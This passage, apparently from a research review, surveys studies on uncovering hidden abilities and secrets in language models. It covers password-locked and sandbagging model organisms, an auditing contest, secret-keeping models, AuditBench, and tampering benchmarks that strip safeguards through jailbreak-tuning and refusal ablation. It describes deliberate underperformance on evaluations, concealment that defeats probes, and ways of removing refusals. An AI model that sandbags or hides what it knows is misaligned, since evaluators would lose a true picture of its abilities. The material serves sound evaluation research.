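Removing the answers from the training text lowers the score after training from 62% to 57%, so the evaluator should discard those five points. The model that never saw the material gains six points, probably from practice with the test, since it had no hidden knowledge to recover. Subtracting those six points too leaves 51%, which is 15 points above the best prompt. The evaluator can reasonably attribute those 15 points of the original 26-point gap to hidden knowledge. The original model gains little, which shows that this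 training does little for a model with nothing suppressed.

The subtraction is approximate because two models may benefit differently from the same fine-tuning. If the unexposed model had risen to 55%, there would be little reason to attribute the unlearned model's gain to hidden ability.

If the unlearned model's MMLU score rises as much as its biology score, fine-tuning may simply have repaired damage from unlearning. If the biology gain disappears when the evaluator scores each answer without showing the options together, the model probably learned to exploit the test format.

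Evaluators will rarely have a copy of the model they are testing that has not been exposed to the relevant knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered models, which can serve as a rough comparison for models of similar size. For other models, evaluators can more easily train on some invented facts and test on others, as Deeb and Roger did with birthdays. This measures how much practice with the format helps, but not how quickly the model would learn real biology. Without such a control, an evaluator can report how much fine-tuning changed the score but should not attribute the whole gain to hidden knowledge.

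If fine-tuning produces only a small gain, the evaluator should, as a control, run the same fine-tuning on a model known to hide an ability, such as the password-locked models introduced in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. If the gain is small there too, the fine-tuning may be too weak to reveal hidden abilities, and the result on the model under test is little evidence that it lacks the ability.

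## Models trained to hide an ability or a fact

When a prompt test finds nothing, evaluators usually can't check whether there was anything to find. The unlearning experiments offered only a rough check, since the original model's score set an upper limit on how much knowledge could be left. Researchers can get a better check by training a model to conceal an ability or a fact, then measuring how much of it they can uncover with different levels of access. They call a model with a deliberately planted flaw a model organism.

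Researchers who plant a secret in a model can measure how much a prompt test misses, which the access gap only approximates. Suppose a model scores 30% on a task by default and 60% when the prompt contains a secret password. Evaluators who don't know the password reach 35% with prompts and 70% with fine-tuning, so the access gap is 35 points. The password result shows that a prompt can elicit at least 60%, so the evaluators' prompts missed at least 25 points. Perhaps no prompt could elicit the remaining 10 points of the gap. Researchers can also include models that hide nothing and count how often the evaluators wrongly suspect them.

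### Password-locked models

The standard way to plant a hidden ability comes from *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, a 2024 study by researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and the University of Cambridge. The study defines a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, it can ask the model to imitate a professional translator but can't include a French–English dictionary. The ability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that works.

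To lock a model, the researchers trained it on two kinds of example for each type of problem x:

{(x, weak answer)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer)}

The weak answers came from a much smaller model, and the strong ones mostly from a fine-tuned copy of the model being locked. Without the password, the locked model therefore performed roughly as well as the small one. The researchers used models with about seven billion parameters and locked their abilities in coding, mathematics, explaining bugs in code, and the multiple-choice test MMLU. They then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers, without using the password, and compared the resulting scores with those the models got with the password.

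On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU, which has one-letter answers, took a few hundred. The researchers suggest that a one-letter answer contains less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the researchers used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, performance often stayed far below its level with the password, however many answers they used. They point out that this weakens evaluations such as Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

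On the bug-explanation task, fine-tuning on good demonstrations did not raise the model's score to the level it reached with the password. The model had learned its strong answers through a form of reinforcement learning, and it probably could not imitate the reference explanations well. Fine-tuning on its own strong answers closed the gap, but an evaluator would not have those. Because the password is itself a prompt, the score from fine-tuning on demonstrations was not an upper bound on what prompts could elicit.

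Demonstrations from one subject often unlocked others. Models trained on 512 examples from a single area of mathematics, or a single level of difficulty, did as well on the rest as models trained on examples from all of them. Transfer on MMLU varied by subject. In a model locked on both coding and mathematics, examples of one could unlock the other, even when each had its own password. However, models with several passwords were less cleanly locked to begin with. Examples from a subject outside the original locking data were not very effective.

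The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where an evaluator can recognise a good answer but can't supply one. In their simplest method, they had the locked model attempt 640 problems, fine-tuned it on the 64 best attempts, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on coding and bug explanations. But reinforcement learning is less reliable the more completely a model hides its ability. It worked badly on mathematics when the locked model imitated a one-billion-parameter model, because the locked model almost never solved a problem, leaving few successes to reinforce.

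Locks added by fine-tuning may also be easier to remove than ones that form earlier in training. In a toy experiment, small transformers locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those locked afterwards, though the number was still small.

None of these experiments measures an access gap. The researchers made no special effort to protect the locked models against jailbreaks, and they warn that the models are a poor test of prompting. A fair comparison requires models that someone has tried to make resistant to prompts.

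### A contest over hidden abilities

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) built such models for a contest run by UK AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability on an evaluation. A red team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged on at least one of the chosen tests. A blue team then had to work out which ones, without knowing how many were sandbagging or how the red team had trained them.

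Both sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that the red team had trained to imitate the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Cedar underperformed on most tests unless a string of otherwise unused tokens came before the system prompt. Oak underperformed only on Intercode CTF, a set of hacking challenges in which a model uses software tools to find a hidden "flag". Indenting the description of the tools by two spaces instead of the usual four unlocked Oak's ability.

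The other three models hid nothing, but the red team chose or trained them to look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives. Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with extra layers that did nothing, which made it look like a larger model.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to prompt the models, read their transcripts and examine their activations. In the second, it had 80 more person-hours and could also train the models. Its judgment of a model counted as correct if it assigned a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to a sandbagger, or at most 50% to a benign model.

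| Model | Truth | Probability of sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging broadly | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team was right about one of five models in the first phase and two in the second. Coin tosses would get 2.5 right on average. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities to meet the thresholds, so the verdicts matter more than the exact probabilities.

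Prompting misled the blue team in the first phase. The team tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, including Bible verses, expecting sandbaggers to improve more than benign models. But Cedar improved less than Yew and less than the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the team's trusted reference. Some apparently irrelevant prompts also raised the scores of benign models. Transcripts didn't help with Cedar either, because its mistakes resembled those of a genuinely weaker model. The team concluded that Cedar was the only one of the five models fit to deploy.

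An earlier practice round suggests that how researchers train a model to hide something affects how well prompts and transcripts can reveal it. The red team trained one sandbagger in that round, Tarun, on examples generated by telling a model to make subtle mistakes. Tarun's errors were plainly deliberate, such as dropping the last row of a table, and the blue team gave it a 91% probability of sandbagging. After the round, the researchers found that a system prompt describing the model as "helpful, harmless and honest" reliably restored its coding performance. Cedar's training left no such easy prompt for the blue team to find.

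### What one demonstration recovered

The next table shows how much the two sandbaggers were hiding. The last column gives the score of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct before the red team modified it.

| Model and test | Without password | With password | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 75% | 90% | 89% |
| Cedar, BigCodeBench (coding) | 44% | 48% | 48% |
| Cedar, Intercode CTF (hacking) | 31% | 58% | 56% |
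| Cedar, GPQA Diamond (science) | 37% | 45% | 49% |
| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 59% | 96% | 100% |
| Oak, Intercode CTF (hacking) | 28% | 41% | 56% |

In the second phase, the blue team chose a problem that the model had struggled with, took a correct solution from a stronger Claude model, and fine-tuned the model on that one transcript many times. This always raised Cedar's performance above the level it reached with the password. The gains were largest on the tests where Cedar was hiding the most, which is why the team changed its mind about the model.

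Training on a different test sometimes worked too. A single science demonstration raised Cedar's score on the hacking challenges by 17 points, to about 48%, and its tic-tac-toe score by 41 points, to 100%. But training Oak on reasoning or coding did not raise its hacking score, and the blue team did not have time to train it on the hacking challenges. The team took the lack of improvement as a sign that Oak was benign and abandoned the only correct verdict it had reached in the first phase. Demonstrations had transferred well between subjects in the earlier password-locking experiments, but those models hid their ability across all the subjects involved. If a model may be sandbagging selectively, training it on one test gives an evaluator little assurance about its ability on another.

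After the contest, the researchers trained Oak on one correct hacking transcript. Its score rose by 35 or 36 points (the paper gives both figures), from 28% to about 63%. In the first phase, the blue team had seen an eight-point gain from prompting, which would bring Oak to 36%. If that was the best prompt, the access gap is about 27 points. But the password, the one prompt known to work, brings Oak to 41%, only five points higher than the blue team's prompting would. With 78 challenges, a single run has a standard error of about five points, so even that difference is uncertain.

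Most of Oak's access gap is therefore performance that the password could not elicit. Part of the extra gain may come from repairing damage, since Oak with its password still scored 15 points below the original Llama. The demonstration may also have taught Oak a better way to approach the challenges. The blue team's procedure kept whichever stage of training gave the largest gain on the test, which favours lucky results. Another prompt might do better than the password, but the experiment doesn't show that one exists. Taylor and colleagues caution that Oak's gain could mislead an evaluator about how much the model was sandbagging.

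### Eliciting an ability and detecting concealment

Benign models also improved after training. Baobab gained ten points on the science test, so the blue team kept believing it was sandbagging there. The trusted reference model gained ten points on part of BIG-Bench Hard. On tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always responded the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

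Whether these gains are a problem depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An evaluator estimating how dangerous a model could be wants the highest score that reflects its abilities, and it matters little whether the model had been hiding them or had misunderstood the task. An evaluator trying to establish whether a model conceals its abilities needs to tell those cases apart. Taylor and colleagues found it easier to estimate a model's abilities than to detect concealment, and recommend that developers routinely train models on the evaluation task to remove possible sandbagging. A benign gain still needs checking in a capability evaluation, because the training may have taught the model something new, as with the memorised tic-tac-toe moves.

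Their result depends on having a correct demonstration of the right task. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not help with any of these models, though it had unlocked some earlier password-locked ones. For open-ended work such as research, nobody may be able to write a good example answer, and demonstrations from one model can disrupt another's reasoning style. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but a model that underperforms consistently enough produces no good answers to reinforce.

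A model with its own goals might also resist in a way that Cedar and Oak could not, by performing well whenever it seemed to be in training and sandbagging elsewhere. The red team trained its models to underperform by reflex, and Taylor and colleagues warn that this may make them easier to unlock than a model that reasons about when to sandbag. But such reasoning could leave evidence in the model's chain of thought. With one blue team and ten models over two rounds, the contest is also too small to estimate how often any method succeeds.

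### What activations revealed in the contest

The blue team had the models' weights in both phases, so the limits of black-box testing alone don't explain its poor first result. The team also used linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. To build them, the team instructed each model to act as an honest or a dishonest character, then trained the probe to distinguish the two sets of activations. A high score on a test question would suggest that the model was being deceptive.

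Cedar scored high on the probes across many tests, more consistently than any other model. This was the team's best clue in the first phase, but the team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them. It had good reason to be wary, since the probes also responded to Baobab's double negatives, and Oak's probe failed when the team checked it by prompting Oak to sandbag. After the contest, the researchers found that Oak's probe scores were no higher when Oak was sandbagging than when they supplied the password.

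Other methods that use a model's internals gave similarly mixed results after the contest. Adding random noise to a sandbagger's weights can disrupt whatever is suppressing its performance. The best score with noise was on average 1.09 times the score without it on tasks where the models were sandbagging, and 1.04 times on tasks where they were not. That difference is too small and variable to identify a sandbagger with confidence.

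These comparisons also favoured activation-based methods, because the rules allowed the red team to train its models against the kinds of black-box monitoring it expected, but not against detectors that use activations. The team could only guess which behaviours, such as using double negatives, might make those detectors fail. Probes may do worse than they did in the contest when a model has been optimised to defeat them.

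### Models that keep a fact secret

The results look quite different for hidden facts. Cywiński and colleagues trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while refusing to reveal it:

- The Taboo model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- The User Gender model gives advice suited to a man or a woman but denies knowing which the user is.
- The Side Constraint model follows an instruction written in Base64, a simple text encoding, but won't disclose what it says.

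The first two models are based on Gemma 2 9B and the third on Llama 3.3 70B. The auditor, a smaller language model, tried to guess the secret from a single exchange with the secret-keeping model and the output of the elicitation method being tested. Some exchanges were ordinary requests, where the answer might contain clues. In others, the prompt was meant to make the model disclose its secret, and if the model refused, its reply contained no clues.

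The two most successful methods control where the model starts writing. In prefilling, the model continues from an opening such as "My secret is:". In user persona sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own. The models were trained to keep the secret when answering as the assistant, and that training may not carry over to text in the user's voice. On the prompts that asked for the secret, these two methods succeeded more than 90% of the time with the User Gender and Side Constraint models.

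Prefilling was largely ineffective with the Taboo model. After a prefilled opening, the model seldom refused but usually gave the wrong word, often "secret". The researchers think that training had strongly suppressed the English token for the answer. Asking for the word in another language did not work by itself, but combining that request with prefilling raised the success rate dramatically. A black-box method could therefore extract the secret, but finding that method required someone to notice that the model occasionally gave the word in a foreign language.

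Prefilling is also sensitive to wording. The researchers tried ten openings on a separate set of prompts for each model. With the User Gender model, the best opening succeeded 88% of the time, while five others scored between 45% and 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. All ten gave nearly perfect results on the Side Constraint model, but none worked on the Taboo model without added noise. The researchers could pick the best opening because they already knew the secrets. An evaluator who doesn't know the secret would have to decide which of several conflicting replies to believe.

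The activation-based methods mostly helped less. One, the logit lens, translates the activations at a middle layer into the words the model would favour if it stopped there. Another uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. On ordinary requests, both methods improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. They gave almost no benefit on the untrained base models, which suggests that they were detecting the planted secrets. When the prompt asked for the secret directly, they still improved on the transcript alone with the User Gender and Side Constraint models, but did worse than prefilling.

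The researchers attribute the difference to what the model has to compute. It must represent gold in some form to give a hint about it, but it may only need to recognise a question about the secret word to decline it. The activations during a refusal may therefore contain no information about gold, in which case even a perfect method of reading them would not find it. Evaluators who examine activations need prompts that make the model use its secret, and they may not know which prompts do this.

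An earlier draft of the paper reported much better results for activation-based methods on the Taboo model. The researchers had trained the Taboo and User Gender models only on data related to their secrets, which biased the models' activations towards those secrets in general. For the revised version, they mixed in at least ten times as many unrelated conversations, and the advantage disappeared. Any study that plants a secret through narrow fine-tuning could have the same problem, because the training that creates the secret may also leave an unusually clear trace of it.

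### Prefilling and the limits of an interface

Prefilling counts as black-box, but not every closed interface offers it. User persona sampling needs even more control over the format, because the evaluator must stop the conversation partway through a user's message and have the model continue it. Cywiński and colleagues call this a non-standard form of access.

Without these two methods, the black-box results are much weaker. Direct questions mostly failed to reveal the secrets, as did a long prompt containing many examples of an assistant giving away secrets. Activation-based methods would then probably have been the best option for the User Gender and Side Constraint models. The advantage of black-box methods in this study therefore came mainly from control over the conversation format. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has that control, so tests on open models can make black-box access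 look more effective than it would be through a restrictive interface.

### A larger benchmark

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared black-box and white-box tools on many more planted behaviours. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden tendencies. One model always flatters the user, another quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

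For each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, even when the evaluator prefilled its reply. Combining 14 behaviours, two kinds of training data and two methods of discouraging confession produced 56 models.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always send messages and set system prompts, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After investigating, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

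| Additional tool | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user persona sampling or raw text completion, with inputs written by the agent | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with inputs from a second model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| User persona sampling, with inputs from a second model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Raw text completion, with inputs from a second model | Black-box | 58.0% |
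| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

In raw text completion, the model continues a text without the usual markers for user and assistant. Steering is a form of tampering that adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs. Here, steering made the models output confessions to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating those faults.

Honesty steering performed unusually badly. The researchers tested five white-box tools, including a second kind of steering. On the models that were easiest to audit, which were trained on documents and had the weaker of the two methods for preventing confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger method, they lowered it by three to four points on average. The best black-box tools beat the white-box tools even on the easiest models.

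*AuditBench* therefore supports the finding that black-box methods can beat activation-based ones, across a much wider range of secrets. But the tools also differed in the inputs they used and in how much the agent could direct them. For the three best black-box tools, a second language model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time, and the agent could suggest what to look for. Three of the white-box tools gave the agent a fixed report on the audited model's activations during 50 general questions. A model that changes its behaviour only for Anthropic staff may not represent anything relevant during those questions, and none of the white-box tools helped the agent find that behaviour.

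When the agent had to write its own inputs for the black-box tools (prefilling, user persona sampling or text completion), it did no better than with ordinary chat. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. Help from a second model raised the success rate for text completion by about 23 points without any change in access. Similar help with the activation-reading tools might narrow the difference between black-box and white-box access, but the benchmark does not test this.

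Activations provided useful leads in some cases. In one group of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, the agent identified the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in eight with a sparse autoencoder, because features related to AI governance led it to ask about policy. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. It succeeded in 15 with the best black-box tools, so the evidence could also be found without access to activations.

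The black-box advantage also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Text completion with a second model succeeded in more than 80% of runs on the models trained on documents, unsurprisingly, since continuing a document resembles their training. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two points, and nine of the twelve did worse. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that auditing tools need testing on models trained in several different ways, because nobody knows which of these models best resembles a future model that hides something.

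### Reading activations and training the model

In the sandbagging contest, evaluators gained most from access to the weights when they used it to train the models. Black-box methods did better in the secret-keeping experiments and *AuditBench*, but the white-box methods tested there read or altered activations and did not include fine-tuning. Because "white-box" covers both uses of the weights, results about different questions can appear to conflict.

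Reading a model's activations reveals something about what it computes on a particular input. If the model refuses before retrieving a fact, or imitates a weaker model without working out the right answer, its activations may not contain that fact or answer. Fine-tuning, however, changes what the model computes. After Cedar was trained on a correct solution, it solved other problems too, so the evaluators could see its ability in its answers without interpreting its activations.

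Fine-tuning is harder to apply to a hidden fact than to a hidden ability. The blue team could train Cedar on a correct answer because a science question has the same answer whether or not the model is hiding its ability. But an evaluator who doesn't know the Taboo model's word cannot write a demonstration that contains it. The evaluator could instead train the model to disclose other secrets that the evaluator does know, then ask for the unknown one. This resembles Deeb and Roger's test, in which practice on some suppressed facts brought back others, but in that test the same training had suppressed all of the facts.

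The secret-keeping models and the *AuditBench* models are public, so researchers could test whether fine-tuning reveals their secrets. A fair test would compare fine-tuning with the best prefilling and text-completion methods. It would also include models with no secret, since a model trained to disclose secrets might start inventing them, as happened with honesty steering in *AuditBench*. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence that fine-tuning reveals more than prompts comes from hidden abilities and suppressed knowledge, and it may not extend to secrets whose content the evaluator cannot guess.

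## Measurements on released open-weight models

Researchers know what is hidden in unlearned and password-locked models, but nobody knows this for a model that a company has trained and released for general use. But released models carry the safeguards that developers rely on, and some are far larger than the eight-billion-parameter models in most of the controlled experiments. Most studies of tampering with released models compare a tampered model with the untampered model answering plain requests, so they provide the access gap's tampering score but not its best prompt score.

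### Nine tampering attacks on 21 models

The widest comparison is *TamperBench*, which covers 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters. Sixteen belong to the Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral families. Some are base models, which have had only pretraining, and others are post-trained models, which the developer also trained to follow instructions. The remaining five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers trained to withstand attacks.

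Six of the nine attacks fine-tune the model on harmful examples. These are full-parameter fine-tuning, LoRA, training in several languages and three forms of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful examples with a jailbreak. Two attacks fine-tune on harmless data, as a developer might when adapting a model to a new task. The last perturbs the model's internal representations without changing its weights.

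For each pair of model and attack, a search program tried 40 combinations of training settings. The researchers kept the combination with the highest StrongREJECT score, provided that the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question.

At least one attack worked well on each of the 21 models. The worst-case StrongREJECT score was always above 0.74, and was between 0.86 and 0.90 for models with seven or eight billion parameters and no added defence. The strongest attack on 14 of the models was a form of jailbreak-tuning that puts instruction-following in conflict with refusal training, with an average score of 0.84. Simpler attacks did almost as well, with full-parameter fine-tuning averaging 0.82 and LoRA 0.81. Fine-tuning on harmless data did much less damage. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the harmless fine-tuning attacks averaged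 0.35 and the malicious ones 0.85.

The result can depend heavily on the strength of the attack. In a separate experiment, the researchers tuned a defence called Booster to protect Qwen3-8B against a weakened LoRA attack of at most 64 steps on data that was 2% harmful. The defended model scored 0.07 after this attack and at least 0.82 after the full-strength version. A developer who ran only the weak attack could have reported that the safeguard was nearly perfect.

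### Differences between families and sizes

Post-training had opposite effects in the two main families. The table shows the average StrongREJECT score after malicious attacks, graded by a small model that researchers can run themselves.

| Model | Base | Post-trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.75 | 0.62 | −0.13 |
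| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Llama-3 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 | +0.17 |
| Llama-3 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 | +0.08 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 | +0.03 |

In the Qwen3 family, the post-trained models were somewhat safer after tampering than the base models, partly because they still refused more often. After malicious attacks, Qwen3-4B refused 15% of requests and its base version 9%. In the Llama-3 family, the post-trained models gave more harmful replies than the base models. The 8B base and post-trained models refused equally often, but the post-trained one gave slightly more specific and convincing answers, probably because it followed instructions better. At eight billion parameters, the difference between base and post-trained models is only 0.03 in either direction, so the family matters little at that size.

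These scores also depend on the grader. The main results, including the 0.74 minimum, come from GPT-4o-mini with a written rubric. It gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct an average of 0.85 after malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 in the table. Scores from the two graders should not be mixed.

Small models can look resistant to tampering simply because they are less capable. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 under the main grader and the 8B base model averaged 0.84, although they refused at nearly the same rate (12% and 10%). The small model's replies were vaguer and less convincing.

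The researchers ran a few tests on larger models, using 30 search trials and one or two attacks. After LoRA training on 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8B models. Under the strongest form of jailbreak-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 and Qwen3-8B 0.89. The two larger models were no better protected than the small ones, even though their search was shorter.

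### Why the benchmark caps the loss of ability

Without the cap on lost ability, the search would sometimes select a broken model. With settings chosen only to maximise Qwen3-8B's StrongREJECT score, full-parameter fine-tuning reduced its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, compared with about 10% for guessing. The tampered model complied with harmful requests, but it had lost most of the ability that could make its compliance dangerous. The cap would have kept its MMLU-Pro score at about 53% or higher.

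The cap is a rough filter. The researchers scored MMLU-Pro on 560 questions, so a result of 59% has a standard error of about two points, and the cap allows a loss of only six points. Because the cap is relative to each model's starting score, the public TAR model, which starts at 18%, can lose less than two points, about as much as its standard error. For that model, chance could easily decide whether an attack passed. MMLU-Pro still seems to be a reasonable proxy for other abilities. When tampering cost a model at least 10% of its MMLU-Pro score, its scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79–89% of cases.

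### How much of the access gap this measures

None of the nine attacks is an input-space attack, so *TamperBench* compares tampered models with untampered ones that receive plain requests. A better prompt might raise the untampered score, so the reported increase is only an upper limit on the access gap for the attacks tested. This limit is fairly informative for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which scored 0.64 before tampering because it already complied with many harmful requests. It scored 0.90 after the worst attack, so its access gap is at most 0.26. For a model that refuses nearly everything before tampering, the limit is close to the full score after tampering and barely constrains the gap.

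The true gap on refusals could be much smaller. In Che and colleagues' experiment, tampering did not generally outperform the multi-turn attack Cascade. Jailbreak-tuning makes the comparison even harder, because some of its success may come from the jailbreak itself, and the benchmark does not test the jailbreaks on untampered models.

### How the safety gap grows with size

StrongREJECT rewards replies that are specific and convincing, but a confident wrong answer can be both. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combined compliance with a test of knowledge. They define the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a model as released and the same model with its safeguards removed. For biology, they estimate these capabilities as:

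accuracy on WMDP-Bio × compliance rate on harmful biology requests

The compliance rate comes from 283 questions about biological weapons, which a language model wrote for this test. The researchers removed safeguards mainly by fine-tuning each model on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, or by refusal ablation, the same basic technique as the abliteration described earlier. They also tried fine-tuning on harmless examples.

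Across five Llama-3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, WMDP-Bio accuracy rose with size, from around 55% to around 85%. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy, but it raised compliance with harmful requests from typically less than 5% to up to 95%. The exception was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which complied much more often than the others before its safeguards were removed.

The safety gap widened with size, in Llama-3 and also in Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. An example using the rounded figures shows why. Suppose that removing the safeguards raises compliance from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and the largest Llama model. The safety gap is then:

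1B model: 0.55 × (0.95 − 0.05) ≈ 0.50

405B model: 0.85 × (0.95 − 0.05) ≈ 0.77

The larger model has the larger gap because it has more knowledge, and it had as much before the researchers tampered with it. For most of the released models, the product stayed below 0.05 regardless of size, so an evaluator who tested only those models would have seen no sign of the growing risk.

Unlike in the unlearned models, WMDP-Bio accuracy is high before tampering. The researchers read each answer from the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D, which works even if the model would have refused to answer. An evaluator whose interface returns those probabilities could therefore measure the knowledge without tampering. Tampering removes the refusal, but a good jailbreak might too. The toolkit includes no jailbreak for comparison, so the safety gap, like the increases in TamperBench, is only an upper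 limit on the access gap.

Multiplying the two scores also distorts the result, because a model that guessed every answer would have an effective dangerous capability of 0.24 at 95% compliance. The shortcuts in WMDP-Bio could explain much of the 1B model's 55%. Correcting for this would make effective dangerous capability rise more steeply with model size. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that their measure is too high if models answer dangerous questions less accurately than the harmless ones in WMDP.

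Fine-tuning also typically lowered the quality of answers to ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, a loss that did not appear in the multiple-choice scores. Larger models lost less, and refusal ablation caused no such loss. The researchers could not run refusal ablation on the 405B model, which they had to fine-tune in a compressed 8-bit form, so the largest model's result depends on fine-tuning alone.

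### OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Dombrowski and colleagues found no indication in public documents as of mid-2025 that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI published such a test alongside its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the 120-billion-parameter version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

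"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" assumed a far stronger attacker than the other studies. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but had expertise in machine learning, could collect specialised data and might have millions of dollars to spend on computing. The researchers continued the reinforcement learning that had produced gpt-oss, using the same training system as for OpenAI's own reasoning models. They rewarded one version, the "anti-refusal" model, for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

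For biology, the researchers also trained gpt-oss to use a web browser while it reasoned. The training data combined public biology questions, internal OpenAI datasets, and protocols into which another model, o3, had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find. The error-finding task targeted gpt-oss's greatest weakness, debugging laboratory protocols.

The public questions included the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP. An attacker wouldn't care whether this training revealed knowledge or taught it, but because it may have taught some, the fine-tuned model's scores cannot show how much gpt-oss already knew.

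The main comparison was with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, High means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get from o3 through jailbreaks or by breaking harmful requests into innocent ones. Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and lower on the other three internal biology tests. It also fell short of human experts at debugging protocols, despite the targeted training. On four outside tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average.

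The comparison with other open models was less even because the researchers did not fine-tune DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, which they acknowledge underestimates those models' worst case. Even so, fine-tuned gpt-oss was only slightly ahead on most of the internal tests. The other models would probably have improved with training too, so its true lead is likely smaller, which supports the conclusion that the release added little to the risk from existing open models. The researchers also warn that comparing each new model only with the last could allow a series of small increases to reach a dangerous level.

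### What fine-tuning added to gpt-oss

The biology results do not separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of prompting. On a set of free-response questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline of 20%. The researchers used jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get answers from the other models that refused, but did not report doing this for the released gpt-oss. The paper therefore does not show how much of the improvement a jailbreak would have achieved.

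Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from adding a browser, which does not require changing the weights. If a good jailbreak works as well as anti-refusal training, and an evaluator with prompt access can give the model a browser, the access gap in biology may be small, consisting mainly of what the specialised biology training added.

The cybersecurity results come closer to measuring the gap, because gpt-oss never refused these tasks. The researchers trained it on 264 competition-style hacking challenges, with a terminal and a browser, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. Its score on those rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks that require a chain of steps, every model scored 0% unless given hints.

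Two other methods, training on another model's successful attempts and having gpt-oss choose among several possible next actions, each gained at most four percentage points. Plain prompting gave nearly the same score as fine-tuning, so the access gap on these challenges must be small for the methods tried. Tampering had also added little to the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct's biology score.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to weak general skills, such as managing time and using tools, on which gpt-oss had already been trained extensively. They caution that their data was limited and their tools simple, so a better attack might have achieved more. They also estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones at least once. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying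 to stay hidden on a live system probably could not.

### METR's review of the gpt-oss study

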